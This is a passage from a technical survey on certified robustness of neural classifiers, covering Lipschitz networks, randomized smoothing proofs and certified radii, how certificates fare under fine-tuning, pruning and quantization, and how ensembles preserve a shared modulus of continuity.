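Size clearly helps at radius 1, although the only earlier result at that radius comes from a network with 51 million parameters. At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter network certifies 41.2% of images, only half a percentage point more than a BRONet that was trained with extra images and is less than a twentieth of its size. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes for one pass through the data, less than the 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet.

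All LipNeXt networks, whatever their size, share the modulus $\omega(t) = t$, so they differ only in their margins and their mistakes. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but contains no attention. Several groups have built Lipschitz versions of attention. One version scores pairs of tokens with a negative squared distance instead of a product, but its bound worsens as the text gets longer. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

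### Smoothing any classifier

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. Let $f$ be any classifier, which we call the base classifier, and let $Z$ be Gaussian noise that changes each input coordinate independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed score of class $c$ is the probability that $f$ outputs $c$ on the noisy input,

$$p_c(x) = P\bigl(f(x + Z) = c\bigr),$$

and the smoothed classifier outputs the class with the highest $p_c(x)$. The only condition on $f$ is measurability, which ensures that these probabilities exist. Any program that assigns a class to every input satisfies it.

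Let $\Phi(u)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ is always $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz. The short proof here uses the Neyman–Pearson argument with which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had derived the certified radius directly in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

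Fix an input $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$. Let $h(z)$ be 1 where $f$ outputs $c$ and 0 elsewhere, and write $p = p_c(x)$. How large can $p_c(x+\delta)$ be, given $p$? Moving the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$ multiplies its density at a point $z$ by

$$\rho(z) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle\delta,\, z-x\rangle}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$. Class $c$ gains most if it occupies the points where $\rho$ is largest, and these form a half-space $H$ with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Choose $H$ so that it also has probability $p$ under noise centred at $x$, and let $k$ be the value of $\rho$ on its boundary. Then

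$$\bigl(1_H(z) - h(z)\bigr)\bigl(\rho(z) - k\bigr) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } z,$$

where $1_H$ is 1 on $H$ and 0 elsewhere. Inside $H$ neither factor is negative, and outside it neither is positive. Averaging over noise centred at $x$ removes the terms with $k$, because $H$ and class $c$ both have probability $p$ there. What remains is that $p_c(x+\delta)$ is at most the probability of $H$ under noise centred at $x + \delta$.

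That probability depends on a single coordinate, the one along $\delta$. The boundary of $H$ lies at $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ on this coordinate, and the centre of the noise has moved by $r$ towards $H$. So

$$p_c(x+\delta) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac r\sigma\right).$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides shows that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ rises by at most $r/\sigma$. Exchanging $x$ and $x + \delta$ shows that it falls by at most $r/\sigma$. (If $p$ is 0 or 1, then $h$ is constant apart from a set of probability zero, and $p_c$ never changes.)

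Nothing in the proof depends on $f$, so the smoothed versions of all classifiers, whatever their architecture or weights, form one uniformly equicontinuous family, with modulus $t/\sigma$ for each transformed score. The sine waves $\sin(nx)$ show why this is possible. They have no shared modulus, but averaging over the noise cancels faster waves more completely. It turns $\sin(nx)$ into $e^{-n^2\sigma^2/2}\sin(nx)$, whose slope is at most $0.61/\sigma$ for every $n$.

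The shared modulus belongs only to the smoothed classifiers. A base classifier used without noise is as fragile as before.

### The smoothed radius

Let $A$ be the top class at $x$ and $B$ the runner-up, with smoothed scores $p_A$ and $p_B$. A perturbation of length $r$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise the corresponding value for any rival by at most $r/\sigma$. Class $A$ therefore stays on top as long as $2r/\sigma < \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)$, which gives the certified radius

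$$R = \frac\sigma2\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

This is the margin certificate again, applied to transformed scores. The factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt2$ because the bound holds for each score separately and not for the whole vector. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ gives a larger radius. The untransformed score $p_c$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) \approx 0.4/\sigma$, which alone would give a radius of only 0.50. At $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 1.16 with the transformation and 0.61 without it.

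No method that uses only $\sigma$, $p_A$ and $p_B$ can certify a larger radius. For two classes, the half-space in the proof is a possible base classifier, and its smoothed prediction changes just beyond $R$. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for more than two classes.

Increasing $\sigma$ can make the shared modulus arbitrarily small, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of their smoothed classifiers was 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 by 224 colour image and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise vector has a typical length of about 194.

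### Cost, certainty and accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image with one forward pass. A smoothed classifier needs many, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Instead, one runs the base classifier on $n$ noisy copies of the image, counts the outputs and calculates a lower bound on $p_A$ that fails with probability at most $\alpha$. If all $n$ outputs agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $p_B$ bounded by $1 - p_A$, such agreement certifies a radius of 0.75 from 100 copies, 1.23 from 1,000, 1.60 from 10,000 and 1.91 from 100,000.

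According to Hu and colleagues, certifying a smoothed model in practice takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, so most published evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. These passes must be repeated for every member of a family. Certifying five models on 10,000 images takes 50,000 passes if they are 1-Lipschitz and 500 million if they are smoothed with 10,000 copies per image. The smoothed models share a modulus without extra computation, but estimating each model's margins takes many passes.

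Bounding $p_B$ by $1 - p_A$ saves effort but can make the radius much smaller. If $p_A = 0.5$ and the next most likely class has probability 0.1, using $p_B = 0.1$ gives a radius of 0.32 at $\sigma = 0.5$, while using the bound $1 - p_A = 0.5$ gives zero.

The two constructions can also work together. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, note that the sampling error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many passes. A flatter base model also reduces the error, because a class score with Lipschitz constant $L$ has variance at most $\sigma^2L^2$ under the noise. Delattre and colleagues average these scores instead of counting votes and use a confidence bound that depends on the observed variance. With 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the safety allowance on each average is about 0.013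 at a variance of 0.09 and 0.006 at a variance of 0.01.

Sampling also makes the guarantee probabilistic. With $\alpha = 0.001$, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average. Hu and colleagues, whose own method competes with smoothing, argue that this rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that reducing the risk requires many more samples. But when all $n$ sampled outputs agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only requires doubling $n$ to keep the same bound.

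Deterministic certificates also have a weakness, because their proofs assume exact real arithmetic and computers round. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a Lipschitz-based certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images. They add that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

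Smoothing is still more accurate at larger radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it with a standard ResNet-50 to certify 37% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with 57% clean accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The smoothing result is uncertain by a couple of points because the test sample was small, but that is too little to explain a gap of almost 15 points in certified accuracy.

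The results are closer on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues certified 58% of images at radius 0.5 without extra data, while the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42 with extra images. But LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 92.7%, about the same as that of the unconstrained network in the LiST experiments. All these figures are for $\ell_2$ perturbations, and smoothing is much weaker against $\ell_\infty$ ones.

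Better margins also explain the progress within smoothing. Salman and colleagues kept Cohen and colleagues' certification method and changed only how the base classifier was trained. At each training step, they searched for a perturbation that fools the smoothed classifier, then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Standard adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier, gave noticeably worse certificates.

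## Does the certificate survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning turns a certified base model into a new, uncertified one. If the new model belongs to a family with a proven shared modulus of continuity, certifying it only requires computing its margins. Smoothed classifiers and networks of 1-Lipschitz layers stay in such a family by construction. Ordinary networks stay in one only if something limits how far fine-tuning moves their weights.

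### A ball of weights around the base model

Let the base network have weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_k$ with spectral norms $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and 1-Lipschitz activations such as ReLU. Fine-tuning changes each $W_i$ to $W_i + E_i$. The family to certify contains every network with

$$\|E_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every layer } i.$$

By the triangle inequality, the new matrix has spectral norm at most $s_i + \varepsilon_i$. Multiplying the layers as before gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole family,

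$$L \le \prod_{i=1}^k (s_i + \varepsilon_i).$$

As before, the biases do not affect this bound. The table shows the bound when every $s_i$ is 1, which makes the base model's own bound 1.

| Largest change per layer, $\varepsilon_i$ | Bound with 10 layers | Bound with 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 1.63 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 117 |

With changes of up to 0.05 per layer, a given margin certifies a radius 39% smaller than before in the 10-layer network and 91% smaller in the 50-layer one. The bound can't be improved in general, because if every base layer is the identity matrix and every $E_i$ is 0.05 times the identity, each layer stretches positive inputs by a factor of exactly 1.05.

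After fine-tuning a model, one can measure the norms of its matrices directly, and they never exceed $s_i + \varepsilon_i$. The ball is useful for models that nobody has trained yet. A team can keep future models inside the ball by reducing any singular value of $E_i$ that exceeds $\varepsilon_i$ to $\varepsilon_i$ after each training step.

### How far the outputs can drift

The modulus limits how much a perturbation can change the new model's scores, but those scores may already differ from the base model's at the unperturbed input $x$. We call this difference the drift. To bound it, we assume that the network has no biases and that its activations map zero to zero, as ReLU and $\tanh$ do.

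Let $h_i$ and $h_i'$ be the outputs of layer $i$ in the base model and the fine-tuned model, and let $d_i = \|h_i' - h_i\|_2$. Since the activation is 1-Lipschitz,

$$d_i \le \|(W_i + E_i)(h'_{i-1} - h_{i-1}) + E_i h_{i-1}\|_2 \le (s_i + \varepsilon_i)\,d_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i\|h_{i-1}\|_2.$$

The first term carries the earlier drift forward and the second adds the drift from this layer. The assumptions also give $\|h_{i-1}\|_2 \le \|x\|_2\,P$, where $P = s_1 \cdots s_{i-1}$. Write $P'$ for the same product with each $s_j$ replaced by $s_j + \varepsilon_j$. If $d_{i-1} \le \|x\|_2\,(P' - P)$, then

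$$d_i \le \|x\|_2\bigl[(s_i+\varepsilon_i)(P'-P) + \varepsilon_i P\bigr] = \|x\|_2\bigl[(s_i+\varepsilon_i)P' - s_iP\bigr],$$

which is the same formula one layer later. The drift is zero at the input, so by induction

$$\|f'(x) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|x\|_2\Bigl[\prod_{i=1}^k(s_i+\varepsilon_i) - \prod_{i=1}^k s_i\Bigr].$$

The drift plus the response bounds the change from the base model's scores at $x$ to the fine-tuned model's scores at $x + \delta$. If $\sqrt2$ times this sum is below the base model's margin, every model in the ball predicts the base model's class at $x + \delta$. We can check this condition without running any of the fine-tuned models.

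In practice this requires very small weight changes. A CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 colour values have a root mean square of 0.5 has length 27.7. With ten layers, $s_i = 1$ and $\varepsilon_i = 0.05$, the drift bound is $0.63 \times 27.7 \approx 17$. The 1-Lipschitz network in the previous section certified an image with a margin of only 0.34. Keeping the drift small enough for that margin requires $\varepsilon_i$ below about 0.0009, even with no input perturbation. Running the fine-tuned model on $x$ avoids this problem, because we can then use its own margin instead of the drift bound and need only the modulus.

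### Low rank does not mean small

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune large models. It freezes the weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ it adds to $W$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and rank 8, it trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The rank limits how many independent directions the update can affect, but not how strongly it affects them. Multiplying $B$ by 100 leaves the rank of $BA$ unchanged and multiplies its spectral norm by 100. For a fixed sum of squared entries, low rank makes the spectral norm larger. If the squared entries of $E$ sum to 1, so do its squared singular values. A rank-one matrix then has spectral norm 1, while a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with equal singular values has spectral norm $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. Showing that a LoRA model belongs to the ball therefore requires measuring or capping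 $\|BA\|_2$.

Low rank does not rule out the most efficient harmful updates either. Suppose a layer receives the vector $z$, and changing its output by $v$ would flip the prediction. The smallest matrix that does this is

$$E = \frac{v z^\top}{\|z\|_2^2},$$

which has rank one and spectral norm $\|v\|_2/\|z\|_2$. With $\|z\|_2 = 10$ and $\|v\|_2 = 0.5$, the norm is 0.05. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, prove the general version for a single layer whose later layers are locally invertible. When the desired outputs differ from the current ones on only a few inputs, the smallest update has rank at most the number of those inputs.

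### Fine-tuning inside a 1-Lipschitz parameterization

With the exponential map from the previous section, every layer stays orthogonal however far fine-tuning moves its unrestricted matrix $\theta$, so every fine-tuned version has the modulus $\omega(t) = t$. Adding a LoRA update to $\theta$ before applying the exponential keeps this guarantee, but adding it to the orthogonal matrix $Q$ can break it, because $Q + BA$ is usually not orthogonal.

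Fine-tuning can shrink the margins even when it leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. For example, a two-class model with scores $Qx$, where $Q$ is a rotation, has Lipschitz constant 1 at every angle. If fine-tuning turns $Q$ from 0 to 30 degrees, the scores for the input $x = (1, 0)$ change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.87, 0.5)$. The margin drops from 1 to 0.37 and the certified radius from 0.71 to 0.26. At 45 degrees the two classes tie, and at 60 degrees the model predicts the second class.

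The margins have to be computed again for a fine-tuned model. The original model's certificates don't carry over, even for inputs on which both models predict the same class.

The parameterization also improves the drift bound. Since the new layers never stretch distances, each layer adds at most $\varepsilon_i\|x\|_2$ to the drift, and later layers don't magnify it. For ten layers and $\varepsilon_i = 0.05$, the bound is $0.5\|x\|_2$, compared with $0.63\|x\|_2$ from the general formula. For 50 layers, it is $2\|x\|_2$ instead of $10.5\|x\|_2$, because neither output can be longer than $x$.

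### Certificates against weight changes

Several methods hold the input fixed and bound how far the weights can move before the prediction changes. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020) computes a range of weight changes within which a network provably avoids the errors an adversary seeks to cause. It connects the problem to quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory.

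Quantization moves every weight by a small bounded amount, so a natural model lets each entry of a weight matrix change by at most $\varepsilon$. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the effect on the margin in closed form, without the extra optimization that the 2020 method needs. If the last layer receives $z$, each score changes by at most $\varepsilon\|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, so the lead of one class over another changes by at most $2\varepsilon\|z\|_1$. For example, if $z$ has 1,000 entries of 0.5 each, a margin of 1 stays positive under any change below 0.001 per weight. For a change in an earlier layer, the bound is also multiplied by norms of all the later layers.

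A limit on each entry of a matrix is much weaker than the same limit on its spectral norm. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 0.001 has spectral norm 1.

A deployed model may face weight changes and input perturbations together. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, bound this joint effect. Let each input coordinate change by at most $\varepsilon_x$ and each weight in layer $i$ by at most $\varepsilon_i$. Each number that layer $i$ computes, before its activation, then changes by at most

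$$\varepsilon_i\|z_{i-1}\|_1 + \varepsilon_x\Bigl(\prod_{j<i}\|W_j\|_\infty\Bigr)\bigl(\|W_i\|_\infty + n_i\varepsilon_i\bigr).$$

Here $z_{i-1}$ is the layer's unperturbed input, $n_i$ is the number of its coordinates, and $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The first term is drift, and the second is the altered network's response to the input perturbation. Suppose $\|z_{i-1}\|_1 = 10$, $n_i = 100$, $\|W_i\|_\infty = 3$, and the product over the earlier layers is 2. Weight changes of 0.01 alone contribute 0.1, and input changes of 0.1 alone contribute 0.6. Together they can contribute 0.9 rather than 0.7, because the weight changes can also amplify the input perturbation.

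Tsai and colleagues then tested small MNIST classifiers with a 100-step attack on inputs and weights at once. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, left the model about as vulnerable to weight changes as an ordinary model, or more so. Adding a penalty based on their bound improved accuracy across the range of joint attacks.

Evans and Tanner's more general bound applies to changes in any number of layers. For a fixed input, treat the scores as a function of the parameters and let $L_\theta$ be its Lipschitz constant. The margin certificate then works with weights in place of inputs. A parameter change $\Delta\theta$ can alter the predicted class only if

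$$m(x) \le \sqrt2\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2,$$

where $\|\Delta\theta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of all the weight changes written as one vector.

They applied this to a ResNet-18 image classifier while pruning it, which means setting a share of its weights to zero. One test image had a margin of 2.55, and $L_\theta$ was about 564, so the prediction should stay the same under any weight change shorter than $2.55/(564\sqrt2) \approx 0.0032$. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a change of this length, spread evenly, is about one millionth per weight. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of length 0.0020, within the limit. The prediction changed at 17% pruning, where the length was 0.0914, nearly 30 times the limit.

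These numbers are not a certificate, because $L_\theta$ was the slope at the current weights. The network may be steeper between the old and new weights, so a certificate would need an upper bound on the slope along the whole path.

Evans and Tanner also compared their exact single-layer formula with updates found by training a five-layer network on points in the plane. For the fourth layer, the formula gave 0.104 as the size of the smallest change that produces the chosen new scores, and training found a change of size 0.110 that flipped the class. No successful update was smaller than the formula's value for its layer. In a ten-layer linear network, changing several layers together required a smaller total change than changing one. Full fine-tuning may therefore be able to change a prediction with a smaller total update than editing a single layer.

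### Reusing a smoothing certificate

With randomized smoothing, the modulus survives fine-tuning, but each new model normally needs its own thousands of forward passes per image.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the old estimates. Let $f$ be the old base classifier and $f'$ the new one, and let $\zeta$ be an upper bound on the probability that they disagree on a noisy copy of $x$. Whenever $f$ outputs class $A$ and the two agree, $f'$ also outputs $A$. So the new probability of $A$ is at least $p_A - \zeta$, and by the same reasoning the probability of any rival is at most $p_B + \zeta$. The new certified radius is

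$$\frac\sigma2\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B + \zeta)\bigr).$$

This saves samples because a probability near 0 is easier to estimate than one near 0.5. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. The method also stores the random seeds and the old model's outputs, so only the new model has to run on the noisy copies. If the old model's $p_A$ was already close to 1, this approach saves no samples, and the method uses ordinary smoothing instead. The two error probabilities add, so the guarantee is slightly less certain than either estimate alone.

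Ugare and colleagues tested the method on models they had quantized or pruned, not fine-tuned. When they used 8-bit weights or removed 10% of the weights, the average $\zeta$ was between 0.006 and 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Certification was up to 4.1 times faster than starting from scratch.

Fine-tuning can change predictions far more often, and the certified radius then shrinks quickly. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the old model has a radius of 0.64.

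| Disagreement bound, $\zeta$ | Radius certified for the new model |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

A new model may be certifiable at a larger radius than the table shows, since some disagreements may be in its favour. Fresh sampling would reveal this. The method also requires both models to use the same classes, so it doesn't apply when fine-tuning introduces a new set of labels.

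### What ordinary fine-tuning does to measured robustness

Most fine-tuning enforces no limit on the weights. Its measured effects differ greatly between adversarial robustness, which concerns perturbations chosen to cause errors, and robustness to distribution shift, which concerns inputs from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs. A sketch is usually far from any training photograph in pixel distance, so a certificate for small perturbations does not cover it.

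Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured both in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They used seven methods to fine-tune a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. This produced 231 models, none with any defence against attacks. They measured adversarial robustness on five image data sets with PGD, an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss. The attack's limit was 1/255, which conventionally means a change of at most one step on each colour value's scale.

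On Caltech-256, accuracy on clean images reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% while accuracy on clean images was still improving or stable. The early rise is not evidence that fine-tuning made the pretrained model more robust, because that model started without a trained classifier for the Caltech-256 classes.

The pattern also appeared with BitFit, which trains only the biases and the new classification layer, leaving the earlier weight matrices unchanged. Robustness can therefore fall even when those matrices' norms do not increase, because biases affect which parts of the network are active and how large the margins are.

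Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods by plotting the best combinations of accuracy and robustness each reached during training and measuring the area under the curve. LoRA had a larger area than full fine-tuning on four of the five data sets, but on Caltech-256 it scored 0.23 and full fine-tuning scored 0.26. BitFit did best on the two simplest data sets, and Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules into the network, did best on the other three.

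The results were different under distribution shift. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one visual style from DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art, drawings and photographs, and tested on the other styles. Accuracy on those styles rose and then levelled off, declining only slightly late in training. It peaked at 73% on average with full fine-tuning, and at 61% when they trained only the last layer.

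Pretraining can completely change the outcome. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduce ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that measures only robustness to distribution shift. It has eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tune a model on one variant, measure the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeat this for every variant. The table gives the average change in percentage points for one transformer architecture. WiSE-FT moves the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the base weights.

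| Pretraining data | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, augmented | +1.3 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K | −0.1 | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, augmented | −5.5 | −2.1 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI, 400 million images | −38.0 | −3.6 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion images | −38.1 | −3.6 | −21.6 |
| LAION-2B, text-based classifier | −37.4 | −52.5 | −23.2 |

The models in the first five rows had an ordinary classification layer for ImageNet. The model in the last row instead compared each image with the class names, using the text part of its pretraining. LoRA preserved accuracy well with the ordinary layer but lowered average accuracy from 53.5% to about 1% with the text-based classifier. A low-rank update can therefore do more damage than ordinary fine-tuning.

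The large losses also depend on the training settings. Switching to the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001 reduced the loss for the ordinary LAION-2B model from 38.1 to 4.8 points. WiSE-FT reduces every $E_i$ by the same factor and beat ordinary fine-tuning in every row. This fits the idea that staying close to the base weights helps, but Hwang and colleagues did not measure spectral norms. Their results also concern new kinds of images rather than small perturbations.

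In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) measured the adversarial robustness of classifiers for hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained one group of models directly on 600 examples of the target task, and another first on 12,000 examples of a related task and then on the 600. They attacked the models with TextFooler and A2T, which replace words with near-synonyms to try to change a correct classification.

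The extra training stage usually made attacks more successful. For BERT on gender bias, the attack success rate rose from 43.6% to 55.8%, although clean accuracy also rose, from 76.8% to 77.8%. Across the training sequences Turbal and colleagues tested, attacks became more successful in 83.3% of cases for the smallest GPT-2 and in every case for the smaller RoBERTa.

LoRA gave mixed results. Attack success rose in 41.7% of the sequences for Phi-2, 58.3% for Gemma 2B and 75.0% for GPT-2 XL. These percentages are consistent with only 12 sequences per model, so chance could account for much of the difference. For Phi-2, attack success fell from 59.1% to 51.3% on political bias but rose from 39.6% to 43.2% on hate speech. The LoRA models were also the largest, so it is hard to separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. Turbal and colleagues compared one fine-tuned model with another, so their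 experiment doesn't show how much robustness the pretrained models lost.

### Which predictions survive another fine-tuning run?

Even small changes to the training procedure can alter predictions. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) studied language models that classify table rows converted to text. They fine-tuned the same base model 40 times with different random seeds and compared models of similar accuracy. At least two models gave conflicting predictions for 6% to 29% of inputs, depending on the data set and the number of training examples.

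They wanted to identify these inputs using only one fine-tuned model. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class. Draw $n$ random points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ within distance $\sigma$ of $x$ in the space of text embeddings. The local stability of the prediction is

$$S(x, f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |f(x) - f(x_i)|.$$

The stability is high when the model is confident around $x$ and its confidence varies little. Suppose $f(x) = 0.9$ and four nearby points give 0.9, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.5. Their average is 0.8 and their average absolute difference from $f(x)$ is 0.125, so the stability is $0.8 - 0.125 = 0.675$.

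Local stability is related to the modulus of continuity. If $f$ has modulus $\omega$, then

$$f(x) - 2\,\omega(\sigma) \le S(x, f) \le f(x).$$

The lower bound holds because each average is off by at most $\omega(\sigma)$. The upper bound holds because no term $f(x_i) - |f(x) - f(x_i)|$ can exceed $f(x)$. A small modulus guarantees that $S$ is close to $f(x)$, but no sampled estimate, including a high $S$, proves that the modulus is small.

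The theoretical guarantee concerns a target model $\bar f$. Its assumptions are that

- the fine-tuned models are unbiased, so their average output at each input equals $\bar f$;
- over the ball around $x$, each model differs from $\bar f$ by at most $\alpha$ on average, and their gradients by at most $t$ on average;
- the second derivatives of all these models are at most $H$ in norm.

Then for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ above $2(\alpha + t\sigma)$ plus a term of order $H\sigma^2$,

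$$P\bigl(\bar f(x) \ge S(x, f) - \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32}.$$

The experiments used $n = 30$, for which the formula guarantees a probability of only 0.21, even with a tolerance of 0.5. A tolerance of 0.1 at 95% confidence would require about 9,600 points per input.

The assumptions, however, already imply a stronger statement that needs no sampling. Let $g = f - \bar f$. For any point $X$ in the ball, a Taylor expansion gives

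$$|g(x)| \le |g(X)| + \sigma\|\nabla g(X)\| + H\sigma^2,$$

and averaging over $X$ gives $|f(x) - \bar f(x)| \le \alpha + t\sigma + H\sigma^2$. With $\alpha = 0.03$, $t = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $H = 1$, every fine-tuned model is within 0.06 of $\bar f$ at $x$, and any two are within 0.12 of each other. In a two-class problem, a prediction with probability above 0.62 would then be the same in all of them. If $H$ is 50, the bound is 0.55 and says almost nothing.

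Hamman and colleagues don't estimate these constants, but their plots suggest that $H$ may be large. On simple two-dimensional data, the fine-tuned language models' predictions changed abruptly at isolated points in regions where the models should have been confident. The theory also gives no reason to prefer $S$ to the plain probability $f(x)$, since $f(x)$ is at least as large as $S$ and satisfies the same inequality without sampling.

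The case for $S$ is therefore empirical. The next table shows, for each data set, how well three measures rank the inputs by the spread of predicted probabilities across the models retrained with other seeds. Each measure is computed from one fine-tuned model, and a value of 1 would be a perfect ranking. The dropout method imitates retraining by randomly removing weights.

| Data set, 128 training examples | Predicted probability | Dropout | Local stability |
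|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| German credit | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Bank marketing | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Car evaluation | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

Local stability was at least as good as the alternatives on all six, although on two the plain probability did almost as well. Computing local stability for the Adult test set took 19 minutes after one training run of under 5 minutes, whereas training 100 models and comparing their outputs took about nine hours. On a larger set of hospital records, 20% of predictions had a probability of at least 0.75 but a stability below 0.75, so a user relying on probability alone would have trusted them.

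## Does the certificate survive when models are combined into an ensemble?

Whether an ensemble keeps its members' certificates depends on how it combines their outputs. Averaging the scores preserves a modulus of continuity that all the members share. Voting preserves enough of the members' certificates to certify the ensemble. A rule that picks different members for different inputs can lose the guarantee, even when every member's certificates are valid.

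### Averages, maxima and medians

Let the members $f_1, \dots, f_N$ share the modulus $\omega$, and let $F = \sum_i w_i f_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The response of $F$ is the weighted average of the members' responses, so

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\| \le \sum_i w_i\,\|f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x)\| \le \omega(\|\delta\|).$$

The average can be much flatter than this bound. The opposite lines $Lx$ and $-Lx$ average to zero.

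If each member outputs a single number, their pointwise maximum also has modulus $\omega$. Suppose member $i$ has the highest output at $x+\delta$. Then

$$\max_j f_j(x+\delta) = f_i(x+\delta) \le f_i(x) + \omega(\|\delta\|) \le \max_j f_j(x) + \omega(\|\delta\|).$$

Exchanging $x$ and $x+\delta$ gives the bound in the other direction, and reversing all signs gives the result for the minimum. For the median of an odd number of members, let $q$ be the median at $x$. More than half of the members have outputs of at most $q$ at $x$. Those members have outputs of at most $q + \omega(\|\delta\|)$ at $x+\delta$, so the median at $x+\delta$ is also at most $q + \omega(\|\delta\|)$. Exchanging the two inputs again gives the reverse bound.

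An ensemble classifier can take the median of its members' scores separately for each class. Each median score then has modulus $\omega$, but the fall in the top score and the rise in a rival's may come from different members, so the certificate requires $2\,\omega(\|\delta\|) < m(x)$ instead of $\sqrt2\,\omega(\|\delta\|) < m(x)$.

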